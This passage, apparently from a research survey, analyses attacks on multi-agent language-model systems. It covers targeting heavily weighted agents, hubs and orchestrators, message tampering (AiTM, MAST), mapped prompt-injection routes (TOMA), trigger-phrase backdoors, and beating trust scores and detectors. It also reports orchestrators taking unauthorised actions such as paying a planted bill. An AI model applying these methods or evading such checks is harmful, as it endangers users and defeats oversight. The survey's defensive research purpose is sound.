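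Under the two-thirds rule, it takes the five heaviest models to push through an answer that everyone else opposes. If a simple majority of the weight were enough, Qwen, GPT-4o and Kimi could do it alone with 52.8%. The table gives the attacker's chance of holding enough weight:

| Attack | Random victims | Heaviest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Block every answer with two corruptions | 4% | 100% |
| Block every answer with three corruptions | 37% | 100% |
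| Outvote the other seven under a simple weighted majority | 2% | 100% |

If the weights are public and fixed, static corruption is enough, because the attacker can pick the agents with the most weight before the run. But Trusted MultiLLMN updates the weights between rounds, based on the models' latest answers and votes. If nobody can predict the new weights, a static attacker has only the chances shown in the middle column, while an adaptive attacker can wait for the update and corrupt the models that now have the most weight.

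The protocol encrypts each vote so that only the leader can read it, but an outsider may still be able to guess which models are heavy from the quality of their answers.

Luo and colleagues estimate security with a formula that assumes a model's vote is independent of its weight. This is reasonable if failures are random, but not if an attacker targets the models with the most weight. They also define security as the probability that the leader's answer gets more than two-thirds of the weight, whether or not the answer is right. Their security score rises as the weights become more unequal, even though unequal weights make a targeted attack easier.

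Choosing which agents to compromise matters less if agents can set their own weights. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested an earlier protocol that favours agents reporting high confidence in their answers. When three attackers claimed complete confidence in wrong answers, the accuracy of four honest GPT-5.6-sol agents on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 100% to 10%. With SAC, where each agent does its own scoring, accuracy fell only to 93%.

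### Equal votes: the attacker can still choose by opinion

When votes are equal, no agent carries more weight than another, but an attacker may still care which agents hold which view. Xu and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in their own tests of H-CSC with ten agents, two of them corrupted. Five of the eight honest agents found the evidence insufficient, and three found that it supported the claim. The corrupted agents, which had not read anyone's answer, both voted with the three. The published tie-break order resolved the resulting five-to-five tie in favour of "support", so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's verdict.

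Xu and colleagues fixed this by refusing to certify ties. A verdict now needs a lead of only one vote to be certified, but they prove that only a lead of more than *t* votes guarantees that it is the most common verdict among the honest agents.

Even the stricter rule protects only the opinions of agents that stay honest. Suppose five of ten agents would say "support", four "refute" and one "insufficient", and the attacker can corrupt two. If it knows these opinions, it corrupts two supporters and makes them vote "refute". "Refute" now has six votes to three, a lead of more than two. It is also the most common verdict among the eight honest agents, so the guarantee holds, although "support" was ahead before the attack. An attacker that picks two agents without knowing their opinions gets this result only if both are supporters, which happens 22% of the time.

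H-CSC collects verdicts in one round without discussion, so the attacker has little to read beforehand. The attacker would have to read a verdict in transit and corrupt its sender before delivery. H-CSC assumes a broadcast that delivers the same message to everyone, but this doesn't rule out the attack.

In DecentLLMs, the attacker gains most by corrupting the evaluators that score the best answer highest. Suppose nine evaluators use a single criterion, so that the geometric median is the ordinary median. They give the best answer scores of 60, 64, 68 and so on to 92, with a median of 76. The attacker's answer has a median of 66. If the attacker reads the scores and makes the three highest scorers report 0 for the best answer, that answer's median drops to 64 and the attacker's answer wins. If the attacker picks three evaluators at random without seeing the scores, this succeeds in only 42%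 of cases.

Jo and Park also added corrupted evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. Their protocol still selected a correct answer with six corrupted evaluators but failed with seven, even though most evaluators were still honest. Seven exceeds their formal limit, which is slightly stricter than the honest majority they describe.

SAC's network is fixed, so an attacker that knows the network can decide before the run which agent to surround with corrupted neighbours. Choosing during the run instead does not break the two properties proved for SAC, because they hold in each round as long as no reliable agent ever has more than *F* corrupted neighbours. But the properties depend on the scores that each agent's own model assigns, so a wrong answer that the model scores well can pass the filter.

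In most of the tests, *F* was three, and the seven agents included one attacker and two weak models, all three of which counted towards the limit. When every agent could communicate with every other, corrupting one more strong agent would have exceeded the limit.

### Does a changing number of compromised agents rule out classical guarantees?

A changing number of compromised agents is no obstacle as long as it stays within a known upper limit, although *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* raises it as an objection. Anand and Pappas tested their filter with only such a limit, setting it for six attackers when there were none, two or four. Groups with the filter agreed in all 30 runs, whereas groups without it agreed in 60% of runs with no attackers, 30% with two and 20% with four.

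Byzantine parties may behave in any way, and many agreement protocols rely on coin tosses, which contradicts the survey's further claim that classical theory assumes deterministic and verifiable agents. Only the honest parties have to follow the rules, and code can follow them on their behalf. The protocols do not need to detect who is corrupted, so it makes no difference whether an agent turns hostile gradually or suddenly.

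Jo and Park's DecentLLMs paper contains no theorems, and the survey is wrong to say that it proves unpredictable language-model agents need new verification methods that no classical protocol provides. The paper relies on two established methods, reliable broadcast and the geometric median. The closest it comes to such a proof is an assumption that the errors of honest models stay within a known probability distribution.

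### Which remedies could run in the code around the models

Several cryptographic remedies could run in a wrapper, a small program attached to each agent. The wrapper would hold the agent's signing key, send its messages and count the votes. Injected text might then change the model's answer, but the wrapper would still send the same answer to everyone and sign only once. The group would agree no matter how many models the attacker had hijacked, though it might agree on the attacker's answer.

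This works only if the model can't control its wrapper. The signing key must stay out of the model's context and any file its tools can open. An agent that can run commands on its own machine may need its wrapper on a different machine. If all the wrappers run on one server, anyone who takes over that server controls them all.

Existing designs supply some of the parts. DecentLLMs assumes signing keys, a known limit on message delays and reliable broadcast. Xu and colleagues only simulated H-CSC's signatures, but standard signature schemes could replace the simulation.

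Separating the wrapper from the model also makes atomic sending more plausible. Wrappers can exchange short messages in a fraction of a second, while a model needs time to read new text and respond. Ruan and colleagues measured average response times from 1.3 seconds for the fastest model on easy problems to 370.6 seconds for the slowest on hard ones. An attacker who can act only through prompts would usually be too slow to change a message already on its way, but would have much more time during a discussion between the models. An attacker who controls the network or a wrapper wouldn't face the same delay.

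Secret self-selection could hide the next leader if every wrapper has a registered key and users send their requests to all the agents. The leader would also have to finish its job with a single message. A BlockAgents leader stays in charge through several rounds of debate, so the attacker could still corrupt it after its first message. A group of ten agents can more easily do without a leader, as DecentLLMs does.

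Cryptography can't fix unequal weights. Under a two-thirds rule, a group can withstand any three corruptions only if its three heaviest agents together hold less than a third of the weight, which is an average of less than about 11% each. In a group of ten, equal votes give each agent 10%, so the weights can barely differ. With the quality weights that Luo and colleagues calculated, the group can tolerate only one corruption of the attacker's choice.

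Commit-then-reveal could stop an attacker from choosing victims by their answers. In DecentLLMs, the evaluators could seal their scores and open them together, which would add an exchange of messages but no model calls. The wrappers would need a common deadline and a rule for agents that don't open their scores. H-CSC could seal its verdicts the same way.

Sealing has a bigger drawback for groups that discuss before they decide, because counting only the answers sealed beforehand discards any improvement from the discussion. On MMLU, this loss would be large for Llama 3.1-8B and almost zero for DeepSeek-R1.

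## Experiments that compare random with deliberate placement of compromised agents

Several studies from 2026 compromised agents in groups of language models, either at random or where the attacker was likely to do the most damage. All of them fixed the set of compromised agents before the run, so they tested random placement or static corruption. Where some agents had much more influence than others, random placement understated the danger by a factor of two or more.

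### Random placement in a coordination game

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) chose the corrupted agents at random and kept the same ones corrupted for the whole game. Each group had two, three or five agents, all running the same model (one of seven), and played up to four rounds of Stag Hunt. An agent that chooses hare always earns 2 points, while one that chooses stag earns 4 if enough agents choose it and nothing otherwise. The agents choose in turn, and each reads the earlier choices and the reasons given for them.

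The software corrupted an agent by reversing the choice its model had made, then having the model write a reason for the reversed choice. In groups of five that needed three agents to choose stag, one corrupted agent made little difference, and the groups succeeded in 97% of rounds. With four corrupted agents, they succeeded in 12%, but would have succeeded in 78% if the models' original choices had counted. Most of the drop came from the reversals, and a smaller part came from honest agents choosing stag less often.

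If all five agents choose stag, reversing two choices still leaves enough stag choices but reversing three does not, no matter which agents are corrupted. Placement can therefore matter only by changing what the other agents read. Honest agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the earlier reports said stag than when none did, so an attacker who corrupted the first speakers might do more damage than one who corrupted the last. The published results don't show whether this happens, because they group the runs by the number of corrupted agents and not by when those agents spoke.

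### What an average over placements can certify

A test with random placement estimates the average failure rate across placements, which is the right figure for accidental faults or for an attacker who can't choose its victims. This average also gives a loose upper bound on the worst case. With one corrupted agent among five, the groups failed in 2.8% of rounds. If all those failures came from runs in which one particular agent was corrupted, the failure rate in those runs would be five times as high, or 14%.

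The ceiling soon becomes useless in larger groups. There are 120 ways to choose three victims from ten agents. If one of these sets always breaks the system and the other 119 never do, random placement has an average failure rate of 0.8%, but a static attacker who knows the system would choose the set that breaks it every time. An experimenter who runs 50 trials with random victims has a 66% chance of never drawing that set and so reporting no failures.

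The average also depends on how well the attacker uses its victims. The software in the Stag Hunt experiment reversed every choice a corrupted agent made, even when the agent had picked hare and the reversal helped the group. A purposeful attacker would have left those choices alone.

### An attacker at the centre of a small network

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) varied the attacker's position. Six agents answered multiple-choice questions and revised their answers over ten rounds. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer throughout. In some runs every agent could read every other agent. In others the agents formed a star, with one hub and five leaves that could communicate only with the hub.

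The experimenters used six models and 200 questions, half on common sense and half on choosing the right software tool. They measured how often honest agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one, using only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. This attack success rate averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% in the complete network and 24% with the attacker on a leaf. The order was the same for all the model families, although some models were much easier to mislead than others.

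A randomly placed attacker lands on the hub of a six-agent star one time in six, so its average success rate would be about 31%, slightly below the 33% in the complete network. A test with random placement would make the two networks look about equally safe, but an attacker who can choose its victim does twice as well in the star.

Abedini and colleagues explain the difference with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed in 1990 to describe how people influence one another. In each round an agent's opinion becomes a weighted mix of its starting opinion, its current opinion and its neighbours' opinions. Once an agent's opinion has settled, *ψ* is the weight of its neighbours' opinions and 1 − *ψ* is the weight of its starting opinion.

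A stubborn attacker at the hub never changes its opinion, so each leaf settles at *ψ* times the attacker's opinion plus 1 − *ψ* times its own. Averaged over *N* agents, the attacker's share of the group's final opinion is 1/*N* + *ψ*(*N* − 1)/*N*. An attacker on a leaf has less influence because it must first sway the hub, which also listens to the other leaves. In a complete network, the attacker reaches every agent directly but competes with all the other agents' influence. The table uses an illustrative *ψ* of 0.6 and assumes that agents give equal weight to all their neighbours.

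| Attacker's position | Measured attack success, 6 agents | Attacker's share of final opinion in the model, 6 agents | The same share with 60 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 65% | 67% | 61% |
| Any agent in a complete network | 33% | 36% | 4% |
| Leaf of a star | 24% | 26% | 3% |
| Random agent in a star | 31% | 33% | 4% |

The measured rates and the shares are different quantities, so their closeness partly reflects the choice of *ψ*. The model's more useful prediction is that random placement becomes more misleading as a star grows, because the hub keeps most of its influence but a random draw rarely selects it. The experiments only covered groups of four to eight agents. Within that range, larger groups generally resisted better, and the improvement was smallest when the attacker controlled the hub.

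The attacker that Abedini and colleagues describe doesn't know the shape of the network, so it could not have deliberately chosen the hub. A real attacker often could, because many agent systems have a known central agent, the orchestrator, which assigns work to the others and collects their results.

### Hubs in a population of 10,000

Large populations often have many hubs of different sizes. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents trying to agree on one of two words. In each step, two linked agents each say a word and remember whether they matched. Calling a language model for every step would have cost too much, so the agents followed tables, extracted from four older models, that give the probability of each word for every possible memory of the last five conversations.

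The population started in agreement on one word. A committed minority always said the other word and never changed. The experimenters looked for the smallest minority that could convert the population in at least half of 200 runs. They tested 11 pairs of words in both directions, with the minority on the best-connected agents, on random agents or on the worst-connected ones. These are the medians for two networks:

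| Placement of the committed agents | Very unequal numbers of links | Nearly equal numbers of links |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Worst-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the unequal network, an attacker who took the hubs needed about 260 agents, compared with 1,600 under random placement. The mean minorities required were closer together, at 9% for hubs and 21% for random placement, because some words were hard to dislodge from any position. Targeting hubs never required a larger minority than random placement. In a few cases the required minorities were practically equal, because a handful of agents could tip the population wherever they were placed.

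A rough calculation suggests that hubs have an advantage because they speak more often. The simulation picks links at random, so an agent with twice as many links takes part in twice as many conversations. In the unequal network, the 2.5% of agents with at least 36 links have 55 links on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole population, so they fill about 16% of all places in conversations. A random 16% of agents fills about the same share, as does the worst-connected 35%, with four or five links each. The attacker seems to need a certain share of the conversations, and can reach it with the fewest agents by compromising hubs.

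The number of corrupted agents is therefore a poor measure of an attack on such a population, as it was for voting protocols with unequal weights. The classical limit of one third applies to protocols in which every party counts equally, so it doesn't show that corrupting 2.6% of these agents is harmless. The exact percentages may not carry over to agents that hold real discussions, since these agents exchanged only single words and remembered only five conversations.

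### Trust scores and displayed identity

Agents can also be influential because others trust them. Abedini and colleagues tested a defence in which the system's owner gives the agents ten warm-up questions with known answers and attaches a trust score to each agent's later messages. With GPT-OSS-120B, this lowered attack success from 9% to 2%. But when the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and turned hostile afterwards, attack success rose to 95%. Further random checks during the main task lowered it to 15%.

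Abedini and colleagues call this attacker adaptive, but the agent was hostile from the start and its attack was defence-aware. An attacker who took over the same agent just after the warm-up would have produced the same run. As with the changing vote weights in Trusted MultiLLMN, waiting would help the attacker only if nobody could predict the scores. The experiment did not include an attacker who waited.

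A false label can give a compromised agent influence without any such preparation. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, gave an orchestrator four subagents, one of which had a hidden harmful goal. The orchestrator saw a label for each subagent, such as whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. When the experimenters reversed these family labels, the orchestrator obtained the harmful subagent's answer in 75% of tasks, up from 26% with true labels.

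The effect on the orchestrator's final action was smaller. The harmful subagent's answer determined that action in 25% of tasks with reversed labels and 18% with true ones. Part of the difference may also come from the subagents, because the set of models changes along with the label in the examples that Mao and colleagues describe.

An attacker who can forge labels has less need to choose its victim carefully, because it can compromise whichever subagent is easiest to reach and then make that one look trustworthy. In tests with MiniMax-M3 as orchestrator, however, Mao and colleagues found that even labels verified as genuine increased the harm score in all three software environments, from 17.6 to 24.1 out of 100 in the worst case. Hiding the labels helped on most measures, but not always on the harm score. Signatures in agreement protocols have a similar limit, since they prove who sent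 a message but not that the sender is still honest.

### Wrong answers and unauthorised actions in debates

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debates in which five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. An orchestrator, also a language model, then reads the five reports and decides. Only the orchestrator may change files or make payments. The main tests used GPT-4o.

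When three of the five debaters colluded on the same wrong answer, the final answer changed from right to wrong in 28% of cases. The colluders would have won every case under a simple majority vote, but the orchestrator often rejected their answer because the other side had better evidence. At most 3.3% of the honest debaters who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Sending different answers to different debaters, the classic attack on broadcast, worked in only 6% of cases, probably because it divided the support for any one wrong answer. The three colluders succeeded much less often with newer models, in 7% of cases with GPT-5 and 3% with GPT-6 Astra.

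Compromising the orchestrator changed every answer, while compromising a single debater changed 15% of them. An attacker who compromised one of the six agents at random would therefore succeed about 29% of the time, compared with 100% for an attacker who chose the orchestrator.

The debates gave much less protection against unauthorised actions. When the same three colluding debaters asked for an unauthorised file read, they got one in every run, and when they asked for an unauthorised change, they got one in 96% of runs. The benchmark counts any unauthorised action, including ones the attacker never requested, so these figures need some care. Unauthorised actions also occurred in 49% of runs where the colluders only wanted a wrong answer. In one run with independent attackers, for example, the orchestrator gave the right answer but also saved it to a file, which the task did not allow.

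Much of the difference probably arises because a wrong answer has to displace the right one, while an extra action can be added alongside the requested one. In one test, the user asked only for an address update, and a file contained hidden instructions to read an unrelated bill. Two of the five agents initially recommended paying the bill. After one round of debate all five did, and the orchestrator updated the address and paid the bill. A single agent given the same file read the bill but did not pay it.

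Proofs of agreement do not limit what a corrupted agent does with its own tools in the meantime, so they would not cover this kind of harm unless the agents also had to agree on each action.

### Could these results refute a proof against static corruption?

These attackers did not need to watch the run to find an influential agent, because the hub, the well-connected agents and the orchestrator were in position before the first message. A static proof would therefore have to cover attacks on them. If such an attack stayed within the corruption budget and broke a protocol with a static proof, either the proof would be wrong or the system would not meet the proof's assumptions.

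None of the systems in these five studies had such a proof. The Stag Hunt agents, the word-learning population and the debaters ran no agreement protocol, and a language model made the decision in the two systems with orchestrators. The theorems of Abedini and colleagues describe how far an attacker can move opinions but do not guarantee that honest agents will agree.

No such proof is possible for the star, even with one corruption. A static attacker can choose the hub and keep it silent, so no leaf hears from any other. Suppose half the leaves start with 0 and half with 1. A leaf that starts with 0 can't rule out that all the other leaves also started with 0, in which case validity requires it to output 0. Likewise, a leaf that starts with 1 must output 1, so the leaves disagree. Signatures would not help, because the hub doesn't need to forge anything.

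In the complete network, however, one attacker among six is below the one-third limit, so ordinary software could run a proven agreement protocol on the agents' initial answers. Whenever all five honest agents started with the right answer, the protocol's validity property would guarantee that they also ended with it. The attacks in that experiment succeeded through the agents' discussion, which no such protocol governed.

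Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, came closest to testing a method with a proof. They trained one hostile agent to mislead three honest ones running Qwen3.5-9B, and gave the honest agents filters adapted from protocols with proofs. In debates without a filter, the attacker reduced the honest agents' accuracy from 69% to 25%. Accuracy under attack was 46% with a filter that removes the least supported dissenting answer, and 37% with an adaptation of SAC, in which each agent scores the answers it receives.

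Ju and colleagues do not assume that the original guarantees still hold, because the model still chooses the next answer, as it did with Anand and Pappas's filter. Their results therefore do not affect the original theorems. The attacker's position also mattered in a related game where the agents had to agree on a number. The attacker did the most damage when it was connected to all three honest agents and had no effect when connected to only one.

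## Experiments with attackers who read messages or map the system

An attacker that watches a group of agents can use what it learns to change its wording, its timing or its choice of victim. Only changing its choice of victim makes it adaptive in the cryptographic sense. Most experiments with such attackers have tested changes in wording and timing against a victim the experimenters chose beforehand.

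Four studies bear most directly on how an attacker chooses which agent to compromise. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) intercepted the messages sent to one agent. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tampered with messages between agents over several rounds. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) worked out a system's structure from outside and planned a route through it. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) hid text in one agent that takes effect only when that agent receives a request containing a certain phrase.

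| Attack | What the attacker reads | What it can change | When it picks its victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM) | Messages sent to one agent | Those messages | Before the run |
| MAST, the multi-round tampering attack | Messages on the links it controls | Those messages | During the run, anew each round |
| TOMA, the route-planning attack | The system's final answers to test questions | Web pages or files that the system will open | Before the run |
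| Conjunctive attack | No internal messages | The user's request and one agent's hidden instructions | Before the run |

### Intercepting one agent's messages

In AiTM, a hostile language model reads what the other agents send to the victim and replaces it with its own instructions. Each round, it reviews how well its last instructions worked and writes new ones. It knows the task but not how the agents are connected. Its goal is to make the group either refuse to answer or produce a particular output, such as a wrong answer or an unwanted function in a program.

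The attack succeeded in at least 40% of cases in every main test, and in more than 70% in most of them. There was no earlier attack of this kind to compare it with. He and colleagues did compare different victims, using two toolkits for building groups of agents, AutoGen and Camel. These are the success rates when the attacker wanted a wrong answer to a biology question:

| Victim | AutoGen | Camel |
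|---|---|---|
| Child agent, which reports to a parent | 41% | 68% |
| Parent agent | 67% | 97% |
| Second of three speakers | 44% | 49% |
| Last of three speakers | 95% | 97% |

He and colleagues put the parent's advantage over the child at about 15%, but their figures show a gap of 27 to 28 percentage points. Elsewhere they swap the Camel rates for the child and the second speaker, so those two figures are uncertain, though the last speaker's advantage is large either way.

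Position also mattered in ChatDev, an application whose agents play the staff of a software company. Intercepting messages to the chief executive or the product officer never worked. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the attack succeeded 53% of the time against the technology officer and 60% against the programmer. An attacker who picked one of these four agents at random would succeed about 28% of the time. He et al. tested no separate defence, but they attribute ChatDev's resistance to the fixed goals and outputs it sets for each phase of the work. Attacks on MetaGPT, a similar application without such checks, succeeded at least 76% of the time whichever agent they targeted.

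An attacker who knew these fixed roles and speaking orders could pick the best victim in advance. He and colleagues also tested groups whose links and speaking order they randomized before each question. An attacker might have gained an advantage there by choosing a victim after the randomization, but they always attacked the same agent.

### Choosing a new target each round

MAST is the only one of the four attacks in which the attacker picks victims during the run, based on the messages it has read. The attacker controls some of the links between agents and monitors them throughout the task. In each round, a language model trained for the purpose reads the intercepted messages, then either picks one participant whose message it will alter or alters nothing.

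In one example, three agents discussed a physics question and all started with the right answer. The attacker altered the first agent's message in round 1 and the second agent's message in round 2, then stopped. By round 4, two of the three agents gave the wrong answer.

The attacker never corrupted the agents themselves. The first agent still had its own correct reasoning and repeated the right answer in round 2.

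We can still apply the agreement proofs by counting agents whose links the attacker tampers with. If every altered message travels to or from one of *t* agents, then *t* Byzantine parties could have caused everything the other agents see, so a protocol that tolerates *t* corruptions still protects those others. In the physics example, the attacker altered only one agent's message at a time but reached two of the three in total, like Ostrovsky and Yung's mobile adversary. With plain messages, a group of three can't tolerate even one corruption.

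Signatures would help much more against a tampered link than against a hijacked agent. An attacker without the sender's key could delay or delete a signed message but couldn't alter it unnoticed. Yan and colleagues recommend signed messages but did not test them.

They tested a detector, a language model that looks for harmful content and checks whether each message fits its sender and the task. It judged 68% to 83% of messages legitimate under MAST, compared with 12% to 49% under AiTM. Whether the detector was GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro made little difference.

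MAST succeeded in 72% to 95% of cases, depending on the task and the structure of the group. The two versions of AiTM tested alongside it succeeded in 48% to 85%. MAST beat all the rival attacks in 16 of 18 comparisons.

MAST and AiTM differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of changing victims rather than keeping one. MAST's model was trained to plan its alterations, while AiTM used fixed templates. MAST also set its own goal for each task and was counted as successful if that goal appeared in the final output. Yan and colleagues do not describe giving both attacks the same number of altered messages. Without the training, MAST's success rate fell from 75–90% to 32–36%, but the training affected both which agents it targeted and what it tried to make them say, so the drop does not isolate the effect of targeting either.

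### Mapping a system from outside

TOMA's attacker asks the system questions through the public interface, such as which agents took part and who passed work to whom, and builds a map from the answers. It can't read internal messages. The maps scored 0.94 on average on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented agents and links. An outsider could therefore probably find the hubs that random placement usually misses.

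The attacker then plans a route from an exposed agent, such as one that browses the web, to an agent that can run commands. The attacker plants instructions where the exposed agent will read them, and each agent on the route passes them on. Liang and colleagues tested 180 configurations, combining three toolkits, five network structures, three models, two tasks and two attack goals, with 50 runs each. The final agent carried out the planted instructions in 40% to 78% of runs. Harmless but irrelevant actions succeeded 61% of the time on average and harmful ones 54%.

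They compared the full attack with two simpler versions, one that spread the text without a map and one that used the map but always took the shortest route. Averaged over toolkits, models and goals, the success rates for two of the structures were:

| What the attacker does | Tree | Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads the text without a map | 14% | 11% |
| Follows the shortest route on the map | 61% | 25% |
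| Follows the route predicted to work best | 61% | 51% |

A tree usually offers only one route, so better planning doesn't help. In a mesh, where each agent has several links, a longer route can give the instructions more support from agents that have already accepted them.

The planted text already contains the whole route, although Liang and colleagues describe updating the route as conditions change. The attacker can't redirect the text after reading a message, so the attacker chooses the victims before the run. A proof against static corruption would cover this choice, but the attack can easily exceed the corruption budget. In one mesh with at least eight agents, the planned route passed through seven, so one planted text could corrupt all seven.

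TOMA also worked in 17 of 20 scenarios (85%) on two existing applications, one for research and one for financial trading. This rate is not comparable with the single-run rates because the attacker could revise its text up to ten times per scenario. Using what it learned from one run in the next doesn't require adaptive corruption within a run.

Liang and colleagues' defence, T-Guard, checks whether what an exposed agent passes on matches what it saw. It also gives every agent a trust score and bars agents with low scores from risky actions. In tests on one toolkit with GPT-4o, T-Guard lowered the attack success rate from 48.4% to 5.2%, so it stopped about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Liang and colleagues report a blocking rate of 94.8%, but that figure includes attacks that also failed without the defence. T-Guard raised false alarms on 2.5% to 4.9% of harmless instructions.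 The tests did not include an attack rewritten to get past T-Guard.

### Steering work to a compromised agent

In the conjunctive attack, the attacker has already compromised one specialist agent and tries to get a trigger phrase to it. An orchestrator splits the user's request into parts and sends each part to one of several specialists. The attacker controls the request and the compromised specialist's hidden instructions, but does not directly choose where each part goes. The attack can take effect if the part containing the trigger phrase reaches the compromised specialist.

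Arif and colleagues simulated the choice of specialist with a simple rule. A request about the user's account goes to the compromised agent with probability *α*, and the trigger phrase raises this to *α* + *ρ*, capped at 1. For example, if *α* is 20% and *ρ* is 60%, the phrase raises the probability to 80%. The attacker optimised *ρ* together with the placement of the phrase and the hidden text. Average success rose from 23–33% to 60–65% across three models.

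Much of this gain depends on an assumption about how easily wording can sway the orchestrator. With GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded in 22% of runs when *ρ* was 0 and in 73% when it was 0.8, but nobody measured *ρ* in a real system. A run counted as a success if the compromised agent printed an agreed marker, even if it caused no harm. In Arif and colleagues' results for agents working in a chain, the optimised hidden text alone triggered the attack in 40% of runs with one model and 50% with another, although they say that the phrase and the hidden text are almost harmless separately.

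The attacker chooses its victim before the run, but gains part of the advantage an adaptive attacker would get by waiting to see which agent receives the account request. This would not work against *Algorand*'s committee draw, because nothing a user writes can make a particular party more likely to be selected. There is no such guarantee when a language model assigns work according to the wording of a request, so assignments that look random may not protect a group even against static corruption.

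The defences helped only a little. Several models trained to recognise malicious text caught many of the unoptimised attacks but far fewer of the optimised ones. Restricting agents to an approved list of tools lowered the attack success rate from 73% to 62%, and showing each agent only the part of the request it needed lowered it to 58%.

### Attackers who adapt their wording or timing

Extra attempts can also make observation seem more useful than it is. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) ran 945 contests between language models in which the attacker read a single agent's replies and revised its text for up to 15 rounds. The attacker succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests in the first round and in 7.9% to 16.8% within 15 rounds. But at least one of 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed about 14% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing. Adding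 a paragraph about where the text came from reduced successful attacks from 41% to 26% in six of the scenarios.

The attacker in *Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly chose when to intervene. It watched the tool calls of one fixed agent and could alter up to three results of its choice per run. In a group of agents with equal standing working on HumanEval, it lowered the share of problems solved from 67.5% to 38.6%, while the best rival attack lowered it to 46.3%.

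*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a hostile agent that rewrites its argument each round to stay close to what the honest agents are saying, which helps it get past detectors that look for unusual messages. The attack is defence-aware, and the same agent is again hostile throughout.

Agents can also turn hostile partway through a run without being chosen for their influence. *TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) picked two, three or four of six agents at random and turned them hostile in the third or fourth round. As a defence, a trained network scored every agent's behaviour after each round, then set who could read whom and how much each agent counted in the final decision. With four hostile agents, this defence raised accuracy on MMLU to 65%, from 41% when every agent could read every other. On medical questions with two hostile agents, it reached 61%, compared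 with about 67% for two methods with fixed links.

The results do not show whether this defence would withstand an attacker who waits to see which agents the network trusts, for example from changing vote weights like those in Trusted MultiLLMN.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare victims chosen from messages during the run with fixed victims at the same corruption budget. MAST chooses its victims from messages, but it tampers with links and has no matching version with fixed targets. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much adaptive corruption adds to the danger for these groups.

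The experiment would need four versions of the same attacker:

- One draws its victims by lot before the run.
- One uses the best fixed set of victims, found beforehand on separate practice questions.
- One reads the discussion and chooses its victims as it goes.
- One copies the message-reading attacker's victims and timing from a different question.

The last version is a control that compromises the same agents equally often and at the same points, but its choices don't depend on the current discussion. If the message-reading attacker does better than the control, the advantage must come from what it read about the current question.

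All four should use the same hostile model, read the same messages and control the same total number of agents. The attackers with fixed victims should also be free to have those victims behave honestly until a good moment to lie. Otherwise, the experiment could not separate the benefit of choosing victims late from the benefit of choosing words or timing well. Liu and colleagues did something similar in MADBench, changing only the attacker's goal and keeping the number of compromised agents the same.

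The theory predicts that in a star with a permanent hub, the message-reading attacker will do no better than one that always compromises the hub. In the ten-agent vote described earlier, the message-reading attacker should win every time, compared with 29% for an attacker that picks its victims blindly.

A group with a random speaking order would be another good test. In AiTM's AutoGen results, the attacker succeeds 95% of the time against the last of three speakers and 44% against the second. If the first speaker is no better a target than the second, an attacker who picks a victim before the order is drawn would succeed 46% to 61% of the time on average. An attacker who waits to learn the order before choosing could get close to 95%.

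Differences this large would show up in a few dozen runs. The experiment would need about 360 runs of each version to reliably distinguish a 30% success rate from a 40% one. It could also include groups that count only answers sealed before the discussion. In those groups, reading the discussion should give the attacker no advantage.

An easier first step would be to rerun MAST in three versions. The attacker would choose its targets freely in the first, always alter the same agent's messages in the second, and pick agents at random in the third, altering the same number of messages in all three. Comparing them would measure the value of choosing links during the run, but not the value of corrupting agents.

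The experimenters could first replace an agent's model directly whenever the attacker chooses that agent. They would then need to repeat the test with injected text, which can fail to compromise the agent or arrive too late.

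## Observations of attacks on deployed agents: what attackers see and how they choose

Most attackers that researchers have observed publish a text and wait for agents to read it. No published observation shows an attacker following a group's discussion and then compromising the agents that turned out to matter. In early 2026, however, a misconfigured database at Moltbook, a social network for agents, would have let anyone who found it do this.

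How close an attacker comes to adaptive corruption depends on what it can read, which agents it can reach, how fast it can act, how reliably its injections work and whether one text can compromise many agents. The table gives this profile for four kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | What it can read | Agents it can reach | Speed | Reliability | Many agents from one text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page with hidden instructions | No agent messages | Any that open the page | Waits, sometimes for a year | Up to 8% in a summarising test | Yes |
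| Ordinary Moltbook user | Public posts and comments | Any that read the post | Seconds to reach some agent, often many minutes to reach a chosen one | Not measured | Yes |
| Anyone who found Moltbook's exposed database | Private messages too | Every account | Immediate | Certain control of the account, but not of the model behind it | Yes, by editing posts |
| Attacker with instructions stored in an agent | Whatever the agent sends back | Agents already compromised, and perhaps their contacts | Until the agent next checks for instructions | 63% in one laboratory study | Yes, if the text spreads |

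### Text planted on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for phrases typical of prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. Targeted searches of two other databases raised the total to 15,387.

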